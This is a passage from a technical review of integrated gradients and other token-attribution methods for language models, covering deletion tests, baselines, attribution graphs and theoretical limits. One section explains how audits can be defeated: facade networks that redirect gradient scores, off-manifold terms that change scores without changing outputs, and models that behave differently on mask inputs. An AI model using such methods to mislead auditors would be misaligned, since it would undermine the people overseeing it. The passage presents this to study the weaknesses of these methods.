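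This study ranked tokens by the size of their scores and ignored the signs, which may have hidden a difference between the methods. Words that supported the prediction and words that opposed it could both rank near the top, and the effects of removing them could cancel out. When Madsen, Reddy and Chandar ignored signs on SST2, the gap between leave-one-out and integrated gradients shrank from 19.8 points to 2.9.

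The agency study also contradicts Enguehard's advice about baselines. For ordinary integrated gradients, the mask token gave slightly but consistently worse results than padding, zeros or an average embedding. Fine-tuning without masks may have undone the model's earlier training on that token, a risk that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out.

*Noiser* covers six generative models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Its measure adds soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score. The results are logarithms of the ratio to random scores, so anything above 0 is better than chance. (Methods whose scores differ in overall size also leave different amounts of the text intact, a bias covered in the next section.)

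| Task, average over six models | Integrated gradients | Sequential integrated gradients | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual statement | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Predicting a related word after a distracting sentence | 2.25 | 1.36 | 3.01 |
| Continuing a biography | 1.78 | 2.55 | 3.67 |

The sequential method did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on all six models in the first two tasks, but did better on five of the six in the third. The averages for the second task may be unreliable, because eight of the ten methods have identical results to four decimal places on two Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

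The sequential method and leave-one-out should give identical token scores if they use the same replacement token and target, yet leave-one-out did better in 14 of the 18 combinations of task and model. Both implementations come from Inseq, Sarti and colleagues' toolkit. For the sequential method, Inseq currently takes a Euclidean norm over coordinates by default, which could produce such a gap. If *Noiser* relied on a version with that default, the sequential method's low results reflect the norm more than the method Enguehard proposed.

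## How well do these methods work on generative language models?

On generative models, integrated gradients usually finds influential tokens better than random scores do. But it often does no better than gradient times input, which needs one gradient instead of many. Tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on how it compares with newer methods, partly because researchers ran it with different settings and removed tokens in different ways.

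### What generation adds

Explaining an answer one output token at a time produces many scores. For a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the first answer token has 500 scores and the last has 599, for a total of 54,950 across the whole answer. Users therefore have to decide which output tokens to explain and how to combine the results.

Some of the prompt's influence on a token also passes through earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens does she have?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so she has 12 pens." The model can copy the second "12" from the first, so the numbers in the prompt may get almost no credit for the second, even though they determined the first.

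Gradient methods also need access to the model's weights, because the backward pass runs through the whole network. Companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually provide gradients. If the service returns log-probabilities, users can still compute leave-one-out scores. They could also run integrated gradients on an open model that gives the same answer, but the scores would explain the open model rather than the company's. All the tests in this section use models with public weights, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

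### Zeroing tokens in six small models

Liu and colleagues tested integrated gradients on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word people can predict only if they have read the whole passage. IWSLT2017 pairs German sentences from talks with their English translations, and the model has to predict the last word of the translation.

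For each passage, the researchers replaced the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the correct token's log-probability. They combined the three changes into one score, which is more negative when the replaced tokens mattered more. For Llama 3.2 3B on LAMBADA, integrated gradients scored −0.69, gradient times input −1.12 and a random ranking −0.23. If the paper applied its formula as written, the correct token's probability typically fell to about 1 per cent of its original value with integrated gradients, 0.06 per cent with gradient times input and 22 per cent with a random ranking.

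Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with a padding token in place of the zero vectors. Each cell in the table gives the score with zero vectors, followed by the score with padding.

| Model | LAMBADA, integrated gradients | LAMBADA, gradient times input | Translation, integrated gradients | Translation, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 → −1.36 | −1.28 → −1.61 | −1.04 → −1.27 | −1.04 → −1.46 |
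| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 → −0.77 | −1.12 → −1.32 | −0.61 → −0.70 | −0.77 → −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 → −2.06 | −1.72 → −2.06 | −1.36 → −2.08 | −1.35 → −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 → −1.80 | −1.39 → −1.81 | −1.12 → −1.80 | −1.11 → −1.80 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 → −0.81 | −1.56 → −0.80 | −0.87 → −1.02 | −1.36 → −1.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 → −0.51 | −1.70 → −0.51 | −1.34 → −0.42 | −1.17 → −0.43 |

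The result depends heavily on the model family. On Llama, integrated gradients did worse than the other method in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. On Qwen, the two methods' scores were within 0.01 of each other in every comparison. On Gemma, the scores differed widely when the test used zero vectors but were nearly equal when it used padding.

Integrated gradients beat every other method in the zero-vector test only for Gemma 3 4B on translation. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's architecture might explain this, since most of its attention layers attend only to nearby tokens. But the advantage disappeared in the padding test, where the architecture was the same, so architecture can't be the whole explanation.

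The zero-vector test should have suited integrated gradients because the method's baseline was also all zeros. However, the test removes at most a fifth of the tokens, so the altered text stays fairly close to the original, which is where gradient times input computes its only gradient. Integrated gradients also averages in gradients from points where every token's embedding has shrunk towards zero, and these can distort the scores, as an earlier section explained. The paper used 20 steps, so integrated gradients took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

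Liu and colleagues' methods rank tokens by the size of a gradient computed on the real text. Semantic Scope uses the gradient of the correct token's logit. Fisher Scope measures how strongly a token can shift the whole distribution of next-token probabilities, and Temperature Scope measures how strongly it affects the model's confidence. In 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the best of these methods significantly outperformed the best older method. Some gaps were small, such as 0.036 for Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA.

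Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't take into account which token is correct, yet they usually did as well as or better than methods that explain the correct token. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on most. Their result also shows that a method can do well on this test without showing why the model predicted one word rather than another.

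### When a method scores well by keeping more words

Other tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In "soft" sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of being kept, and otherwise a zero vector replaces it. In soft comprehensiveness, the same token has an 80 per cent chance of being replaced. Both tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change.

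Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these measures favour methods whose scores are high on average. If one method gives every token a higher score than another does, the sufficiency test keeps more tokens, so the model's output stays closer to the original even if the method's ranking of the tokens is no better.

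The effect appears with Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB film reviews, where random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores beat integrated gradients on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. The *Noiser* paper's comparison of six generative models, described in the previous section, used similar measures, so this bias may have affected its results too.

Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, a power of 1/2 turns scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The ranking stays the same, but the expected number of words kept rises from 1.10 to 1.60. They repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and take the area under the resulting curve.

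They applied the corrected measures to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. The five datasets cover film reviews (IMDB and SST2), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) and biographies to continue (WikiBio). The table shows averages over the five datasets, and higher is better for every score.

| Measure and model | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Random |
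|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Llama 8B | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | 0.458 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Sufficiency, Llama 70B | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.377 |

Integrated gradients was clearly better than random on sufficiency for all three models. On comprehensiveness, it beat random only for Llama 8B, and much of that lead came from BoolQ, where it scored 2.153 against 1.888 for random. Without BoolQ, it averaged 0.542 and random averaged 0.502. Scores can exceed 1 because removing some of the words can change the output more than removing all of them.

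Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, meaning that the sufficiency test kept more than about half of the words or the comprehensiveness test removed more than about half. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order.

They also ran an ordinary deletion test, which removes words in order of their scores, 5 per cent at a time, and records how often the predicted class changes. On the IMDB reviews, removing the words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the prediction slightly less often than removing random words. The area under the curve for Llama 8B was 0.169 with integrated gradients and 0.177 with random scores, and for Mistral it was 0.173 and 0.189. But when they started from an empty text and added words in the same order, integrated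 gradients restored the original prediction much sooner than random scores did.

Capped-sum redundancy can explain part of this pattern, since a single hostile word may be enough to make the prediction negative. It doesn't explain why removing the top-ranked words had less effect than removing words at random. The result is poor compared with those for the small classifiers in the previous section, where integrated gradients did far better than random.

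Integrated gradients was also slow in this test. With 16 steps, it took 6.45 seconds per review on Llama 8B, ten times as long as gradient × input.

### A distracting story before the evidence

Pramanik and colleagues compared integrated gradients with their own method, HETA, on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. HETA had the highest score in every test. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters), in a task that places distracting sentences between related words, HETA scored 10.3 on soft comprehensiveness and integrated gradients scored 1.87.

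These tests used soft measures without Huang and Chan's correction, so the gap may partly reflect how many words each method removed. The numbers also can't be compared across the two papers because their scales differ. Under Huang and Chan's definitions, soft sufficiency lies between 0 and 1 and soft comprehensiveness is never negative, but Pramanik and colleagues report values such as 2.31 for sufficiency and −1.48 for comprehensiveness.

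The other methods ranked less consistently than the paper suggests. It describes ReAgent, which replaces words and observes the effect, as consistently second. In its table, however, integrated gradients beat ReAgent on soft comprehensiveness for GPT-J in all three tasks, including by 1.87 to 1.68 in the distraction task. On Llama 3.1 70B, ReAgent beat integrated gradients by 1.55 to 0.13.

Pramanik and colleagues also built a test that removes no words. Each of its 2,000 texts begins with part of a story and continues with a science passage that contains the answer to a question. A good attribution for the first token of the answer should favour the science passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words, and the researchers kept only the words that both had marked. The score is the share of a method's attribution that falls on those words in the science passage, minus the share that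 falls on the story.

Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on the four models, so it gave more credit to the irrelevant story than to the evidence. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But by the paper's definition, a method that gives no token a negative score, such as HETA, can't get more than 1 on this test, because the shares of the whole text add up to 1. The published figures must therefore be on some other scale, so the size of HETA's lead means little.

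Another flaw in the design is that the story always comes first, which may matter for integrated gradients in particular. Liu and colleagues found that large gradients near an all-zero baseline concentrate on the earliest tokens, so integrated gradients could favour the story whatever it contained. Putting the science passage first in half of the texts would show whether the negative scores come from the story's position or its content.

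### Why this word and not another?

A token can raise the probability of an answer without explaining why the model preferred it to a particular alternative. A contrastive target addresses this by explaining the difference between two outputs. For two possible next tokens a and b, the target is

ln P(a) − ln P(b) = z_a − z_b

where z_a and z_b are their logits. The log-probabilities include a term that depends on all the other tokens in the vocabulary, but it is the same for a and b and cancels out.

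Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. In a simple additive model, the scores might be as follows.

| Token | Score for the logit of "are" | Score for the logit of "is" | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "keys" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "cabinet" | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

If we explain only the logit of "are", "The" looks most important, because it makes a verb more likely. But "The" raises the logits of both verbs equally, so its contrastive score is zero. The plural "keys" favours "are", and the singular "cabinet" favours "is". Because integrated gradients satisfies linearity, the contrastive scores equal the scores for one output minus those for the other, provided that both sets use the same baseline and keep their signs.

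*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of target to change a model's behaviour. Each question has a preferred answer and a dispreferred one, such as a truthful and a false answer, and the target is the log-probability of the whole preferred answer minus that of the whole dispreferred answer. For text models, the method uses integrated gradients with only 5 steps. It adds up each token's coordinate scores, keeping their signs, so a positive total means that the token favours the preferred answer.

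They checked the signs by removing tokens from questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the model favour the truthful answer more, and removing those with the most positive scores had the opposite effect. This suggests that the highest and lowest scores have the correct signs. A method that ignores the target could not produce this result, because its scores don't distinguish tokens that support the truthful answer from tokens that work against it.

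The rest of their system uses the scores to steer the model:

1. Replace the three most positive tokens with the baseline and record how the model's internal activations change.
2. Do the same for the three most negative tokens.
3. Repeat this for 50 examples and find the main direction of change for each group at every layer.
4. Subtract the direction for the negative tokens from the direction for the positive ones.
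5. Add the result to the model's activations whenever it answers a new question.

Steering with tokens selected by attribution raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 34.15 to 47.37 per cent, and Qwen's from 51.41 to 59.85 per cent. Another steering method, which doesn't use attribution to select tokens, reached 44.62 per cent with Llama and 56.74 per cent with Qwen. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without attribution. The remaining gap of about 3 percentage points may come from the choice of tokens or from other differences between the two methods.

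Nguyen and colleagues report that integrated gradients was more effective in their system than other attribution methods. This is evidence that it is useful for picking a few tokens with the right sign, but weaker evidence about the rest of the scores, because the system never uses them. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that attribution quality can vary with the model and the baseline.

### Why the results conflict

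The effect of the replacement token is clearest because Liu and colleagues varied it while testing the same models on the same passages. For Gemma 3 1B on LAMBADA, replacing words with padding instead of zeros eliminated gradient times input's 0.87 lead over integrated gradients. If two methods switch ranks or tie when the test removes words differently, neither result shows that one is better in general.

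The number of steps could also matter. These tests used between 5 and 20 steps, whereas Wang and Atanasova needed about 500 or more, so a low score may partly reflect a badly approximated integral. But rankings can be stable even when the totals are wrong, which may be why 5 steps were enough for Nguyen and colleagues to find three useful tokens at each end of the ranking. Running the same test with 20 and 500 steps would show how much the approximation error affects the scores.

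Researchers also combine coordinate scores into token scores in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues sum the signed scores, while Liu and colleagues take their Euclidean norm, which drops the signs. As in the study of agency ratings, tokens with opposite effects can then rank close together, which worsens results on the deletion test.

The tests also differ in which output they measure. Liu and colleagues record the probability of the correct token, while Huang and Chan's measures record any shift in the next-token probabilities. An input token that only shifts probability from one wrong word to another would count in Huang and Chan's measures but hardly in Liu and colleagues' test.

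How well each method performs also depends on the model. With the same baseline, number of steps and replacement token, integrated gradients tied with gradient times input on Qwen but did much worse on Llama 3.2 3B. No single ranking of the methods is likely to hold for every generative model, so anyone explaining a particular model should test the candidate methods on that model, with its usual kind of prompt.

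### Tracing influence through the answer

The usual way to explain a long answer is to score the preceding tokens for each output token, discard the scores of earlier answer tokens, and add up the scores of each prompt token. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores any influence that passes through the answer. In the example about the pens, this method would discard the score of the first "12" and leave almost no explanation for the second.

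Their method, CAGE, keeps the discarded scores and builds a graph from them. An arrow runs from each token to every later answer token, and its weight is the share of credit that the earlier token gets for the later one. Any attribution method can supply the original scores. CAGE sets negative scores to 0 and rescales the rest so that the weights of the arrows into each answer token add up to 1.

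The influence of a prompt token on an output is then the sum over all routes between them, with the weights multiplied along each route. If A is the table of weights, the total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influences, A² those that pass through one other token, and so on. The sum is finite because arrows only run forwards.

Suppose the weights for the pens are those in the first two columns of numbers below. All the other tokens are left out to keep the example small.

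| Token | Weight for the first "12" | Weight for the second "12" | Total influence on the second "12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" (prompt) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 |
| "4" (prompt) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 |
| "pens" (prompt) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
| First "12" (answer) | – | 0.90 | – |

The second "12" gets 90 per cent of its credit from the first "12", which gets 45 per cent of its credit from "3". The total credit for "3" is therefore 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. If we had looked only at direct influence, "pens" would have been the only prompt token with any credit.

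Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets that require retrieving several facts or reasoning in steps. They compared it with the usual sum for five attribution methods and report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent, with a maximum of 134 per cent. These gains suggest that indirect influence matters in such tasks. The two approaches are the same when the answer is a single token.

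The rules that make the graph easy to compute also discard information. Setting negative scores to 0 removes any word that made an output less likely, such as "not" in the earlier examples. Walker and Ewetz do this because negative values can cancel out or change sign repeatedly as they pass along the graph. Rescaling also loses the total of the original scores. If the scores for one answer token add up to 4 and those for another add up to 0.04, both sets add up to 1 after rescaling.

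Multiplying weights can also give credit to the wrong word. Suppose one instruction in the prompt makes the model write numbers as digits, another determines that the number is 12, and each gets half of the credit for the first "12". If a later step uses only the value, the instruction about digits has no effect on that step, but the graph still gives it half of the credit that passes through "12". Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

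A more direct check is to change the prompt and have the model write the whole answer again. If "3" becomes "5" and the final answer becomes 20, the number in the prompt mattered, whether it affected the final answer directly or through the text the model wrote before it. The model has to write a new answer for every change, and with random sampling the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

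### Scoring whole sentences of a reasoning trace

Models that reason at length can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so token scores become slow to compute and hard to read. Like earlier work, Walker and Ewetz score whole sentences. With integrated gradients, a sentence's score is the sum of its token scores. Completeness still holds because grouping the scores doesn't change their total.

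We can also divide the output into sentences. One run can explain a whole output sentence, just as it can a whole answer, if the sentence's own tokens stay fixed. For a trace of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences, at 50 steps per run, explaining every sentence takes 2,500 forward and backward passes, compared with 50,000 for explaining every token separately.

Signs matter even more when scoring sentences than when scoring single tokens. Suppose a short sentence has two tokens that score 0.5 each, and a long one has ten tokens that score 0.1 and ten that score −0.1. If we add the signed scores, the short sentence gets 1 and the long one gets 0. If we add absolute values instead, the long sentence gets 2 and ranks first. Unsigned scores therefore tend to favour long sentences.

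Larger units also make the problem of multiplied weights worse. A sentence in a reasoning trace may state two facts when a later step uses only one. A graph between sentences passes credit back to the sources of both facts, while a graph between tokens can keep the two facts separate.

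## When can token scores mislead about why a model answered?

Each token's score is its share of the difference between the model's output on a text and its output on a baseline. People who read the scores often want to know instead what the model would do if a word changed, whether it relies on a certain cue, or how it reached its answer. Even exact scores can suggest the wrong answer to these questions.

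### Predicting what the model would do

A positive score from integrated gradients does not reliably show that more of the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not reliably show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

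Four functions of a single feature x show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Each function has two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.5, and the second piece continues past 1.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
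| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the whole change in output. The feature therefore gets the same score in A, B and C, although a small increase in x raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. A and D are identical from 0.5 upwards, but the feature's score differs between them because D's output is already 1 at the baseline.

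The theorem generalises this example under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must lie outside the range of values we are asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight pieces outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. For any local behaviour and any score we choose, some model in the class then has both. Suppose we use only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. In the worst case,

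P(correct if the model has behaviour 1) + P(correct if it has behaviour 2) ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

A worst-case result gives little information about how often trained models behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also state an average-case result for the functions a·xⁿ − x with a random a, in which the sign of the score at an input of 1 differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. This result seems to need an extra condition, such as baseline values that average to zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the condition they state, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time.

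Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of numerical tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients was close to chance at answering these questions in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The questions concerned changes of at most 10 per cent of a feature's range in either direction, which suits methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input.

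None of the datasets contained text. In text, small changes to an embedding don't correspond to any edit, and people usually want to know what happens when a token is removed or replaced. Integrated gradients can't show this either, since it gives the same scores in both toy models. An exact sequential score gives the effect of replacing a token with the mask token, but it doesn't predict the effect of replacing it with another word.

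Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, we can try n random values within a distance δ of the actual one. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, this detects an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never reports an effect that isn't there. With several features at once the number of runs grows exponentially. In their example with ten features, detecting a 1 per cent change in output over 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. Fortunately, testing one specific replacement for one token takes only one extra run.

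Scores can also describe the model correctly but mislead readers about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose x1 is the signal plus noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the model computes x1 − x2. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −2. The score for x2 is correct because the model uses it, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that x2 is evidence about the target.

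### Does the highlighting depend on the model?

If a method explains what a model has learned, its scores should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. In one example, the integrated-gradients map of a bird was still recognisable as a bird after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

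A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Integrated gradients still produced pictures of handwritten digits that a viewer might have accepted as explanations.

Integrated gradients can produce a noisy picture of the input even when the gradients are random, largely because it multiplies them by x_ij − x′_ij. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness.

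Sundararajan, one of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already replied with Taly to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), attributed the paper's result to two choices in its analysis. The workshop paper ignored the signs of the scores, and it included black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image and score 0 in any network when the baseline is black. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two random positive vectors with the same half of their entries set to zero have a correlation above 0.8.

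Without the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. We would expect this from multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, which gave 0.42. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Adebayo and colleagues' later paper reports the same drop for signed scores, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers. They also agree that people look at pictures. Sundararajan and Taly concede that careless displays can lose the information in the scores, and add that their reply doesn't show that the method is trustworthy.

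Neither side tested text, but the formula suggests what to expect. Suppose random weights make the average gradient for a token a vector of independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The token's score, the sum over its coordinates, then has mean 0 and standard deviation

σ × ‖x_i − x′_i‖

where ‖x_i − x′_i‖ is the distance between the token's embedding and the baseline's. A token twice as far from the baseline typically gets a score twice as large, with a random sign. If the software highlights tokens by the size of their scores, it may therefore mark much the same words in a model that has learned nothing. Anyone can check this by running the same text through a copy of the model with random weights.

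Passing the test is not strong evidence for a method, and failing it may reflect the images as much as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a map that depended on the model had to favour one of them. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, passed on these images.

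### Models and inputs designed to mislead

A company that has to let outsiders audit its model might want to make token scores misleading to hide what the model relies on. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed how to do this for a text classifier in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small "facade" network to give nearly equal outputs for all classes while having large gradients on a chosen word, such as the first word in the input. Then they merged it with a BERT classifier by adding the two outputs. The merged sentiment model gave the same prediction as the original 99 per cent of the time.

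The table shows how often the first word got the highest score on sentiment sentences.

| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Original plus facade | 99.5% | 2.8% |
| Original retrained to have small gradients, plus facade | 99.7% | 47.8% |
| Facade alone | 100% | 100% |

Integrated gradients resisted the simple attack here and on three other tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, since the two models make almost the same predictions. Linearity explains it more directly, because if the target is a logit, the merged model's scores are the original's plus the facade's. The facade alone always ranked the first word highest, so its scores must have been small compared with the original's. The facade's scores had more influence after retraining shrank the original model's gradients, though on a task about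 whether one sentence implies another, the figure rose only to 5.6 per cent.

Implementation invariance offers no protection against an attacker who changes the model only between words. Take the product model and add

60 · (x1 · x2² − x1 · x2)

This term is 0 whenever each word is either present or absent, so adding it doesn't change the output for any text. But with integrated gradients, it adds −10 to the first word's score and +10 to the second's, changing them from (0.5, 0.5) to (−9.5, 10.5). The scores still add up to 1, so the completeness check doesn't detect the change.

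*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this for gradients. Real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a model's gradient in directions that lead away from the data can take any value without changing the model's output on the data.

This trick doesn't change exact sequential scores, because they don't depend on the model's behaviour between words. But a developer could train the model to behave differently whenever its input contains a mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes a similar attack on LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values, in which the model discriminates on ordinary data but gives harmless answers on the methods' artificial inputs. Replacements that are ordinary words would be harder for the model to detect and evade.

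An attacker may be able to manipulate an explanation by changing only the input. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) found that barely visible changes to images could turn the explanation into any picture the attacker chose while leaving all the class probabilities about the same. The paper gives an upper bound on how much the explanation can change. The bound is proportional to the curvature of the surface on which the network's output is constant, so smoother networks are harder to attack. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that such attacks also work on models that combine images and text, across several architectures and explanation methods, without full access to the model.

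This recent result confirms the danger for images. It doesn't carry over directly to text-only models, because an attacker can't make an invisibly small change to a word and has to swap, add or delete whole tokens.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Like Zhou and Shah, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested methods on text classifiers trained with planted clues, which they call shortcuts. They took film reviews from SST2 and IMDB and a set of comments labelled for toxicity. To each set they added examples that made it 20 per cent larger, with new tokens inserted and the label determined by one of three rules:

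- One token: a special token indicates the class.
- Token in context: the special token indicates the class only if a second special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two special tokens appear, and whichever comes first indicates the class.

To confirm that the models had learned the rules, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut. These models were almost always right, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, as they would be if they were guessing. When tokens are ranked by score, the shortcut tokens should therefore take the top one or two places, and precision is again the share of shortcut tokens that do.

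The table gives the precision for BERT. The three figures in each cell are for SST2, IMDB and the toxicity data.

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask, logit | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
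| Integrated gradients, mask, probability | 0.48, 0.80, 0.28 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.29 | 0.56, 0.48, 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, padding, logit | 0.79, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.14, 0.27, 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros, logit | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |

The simplest method, the Euclidean norm of the gradient at the real text, performed best. It needs no baseline, and its scores have no sign. Integrated gradients often missed the important token even when a single token determined the label. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely changed its results, so numerical error was not the main problem.

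With the mask baseline, explaining the logit worked better than explaining the probability in all nine cases. Earlier experiments had tested this choice only on images, not text. The mask token also worked better than padding as a baseline in eight of nine cases, consistent with Enguehard's deletion tests.

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient times input in every case. This may be because BERT rescales embeddings, which would make the gradients along most of the line from the baseline to the input differ mostly in size. Averaging them would then leave the ranking of tokens unchanged.

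But the methods ranked differently on an LSTM, an older type of network. Integrated gradients with an "unknown word" baseline scored between 0.71 and 1.00, while gradient size identified only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues also point out that a method that works with one token may not work with two. They tested only one trained copy of each model, on English texts with two classes.

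Gradient size seems to outperform integrated gradients on newer models too. It did so on most of the decoder-only models in Liu and colleagues' 2026 deletion tests, described in the previous section. A planted-shortcut test on such models would be stronger evidence.

*Noiser* uses a measure called answerability to avoid deleting words. The top-ranked words are given to a second language model to test whether it can recover the first model's output. Suppose the first model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A second model given "capital" and "France" can guess the answer, whether or not the first model relied on those words. So answerability mainly measures whether the words make sense as evidence for the answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

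### "Not" acting on "good"

Let x1 stand for "good" and x2 for "not", and suppose a classifier's logit for positive sentiment is

F = 2 · x1 − 4 · x1 · x2

Suppose a model's logit is 2 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone, −2 for "not good", and 0 when both words are absent. For the text "not good", integrated gradients with both words absent in the baseline gives "good" a score of 0 and "not" a score of −2. But "good" raises the logit by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 2 when "not" is present. Its score is 0 because these two effects average to 0, and no single number can describe both.

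Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score groups of features as well as single ones. The user supplies the groups, usually the phrases in a sentence's grammatical structure. For a group S, let z be the movement from baseline to input in the coordinates that belong to S, and 0 in all others. The method integrates the slope in that direction along the straight line:

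IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + α(x − x′)) · z/‖z‖ dα

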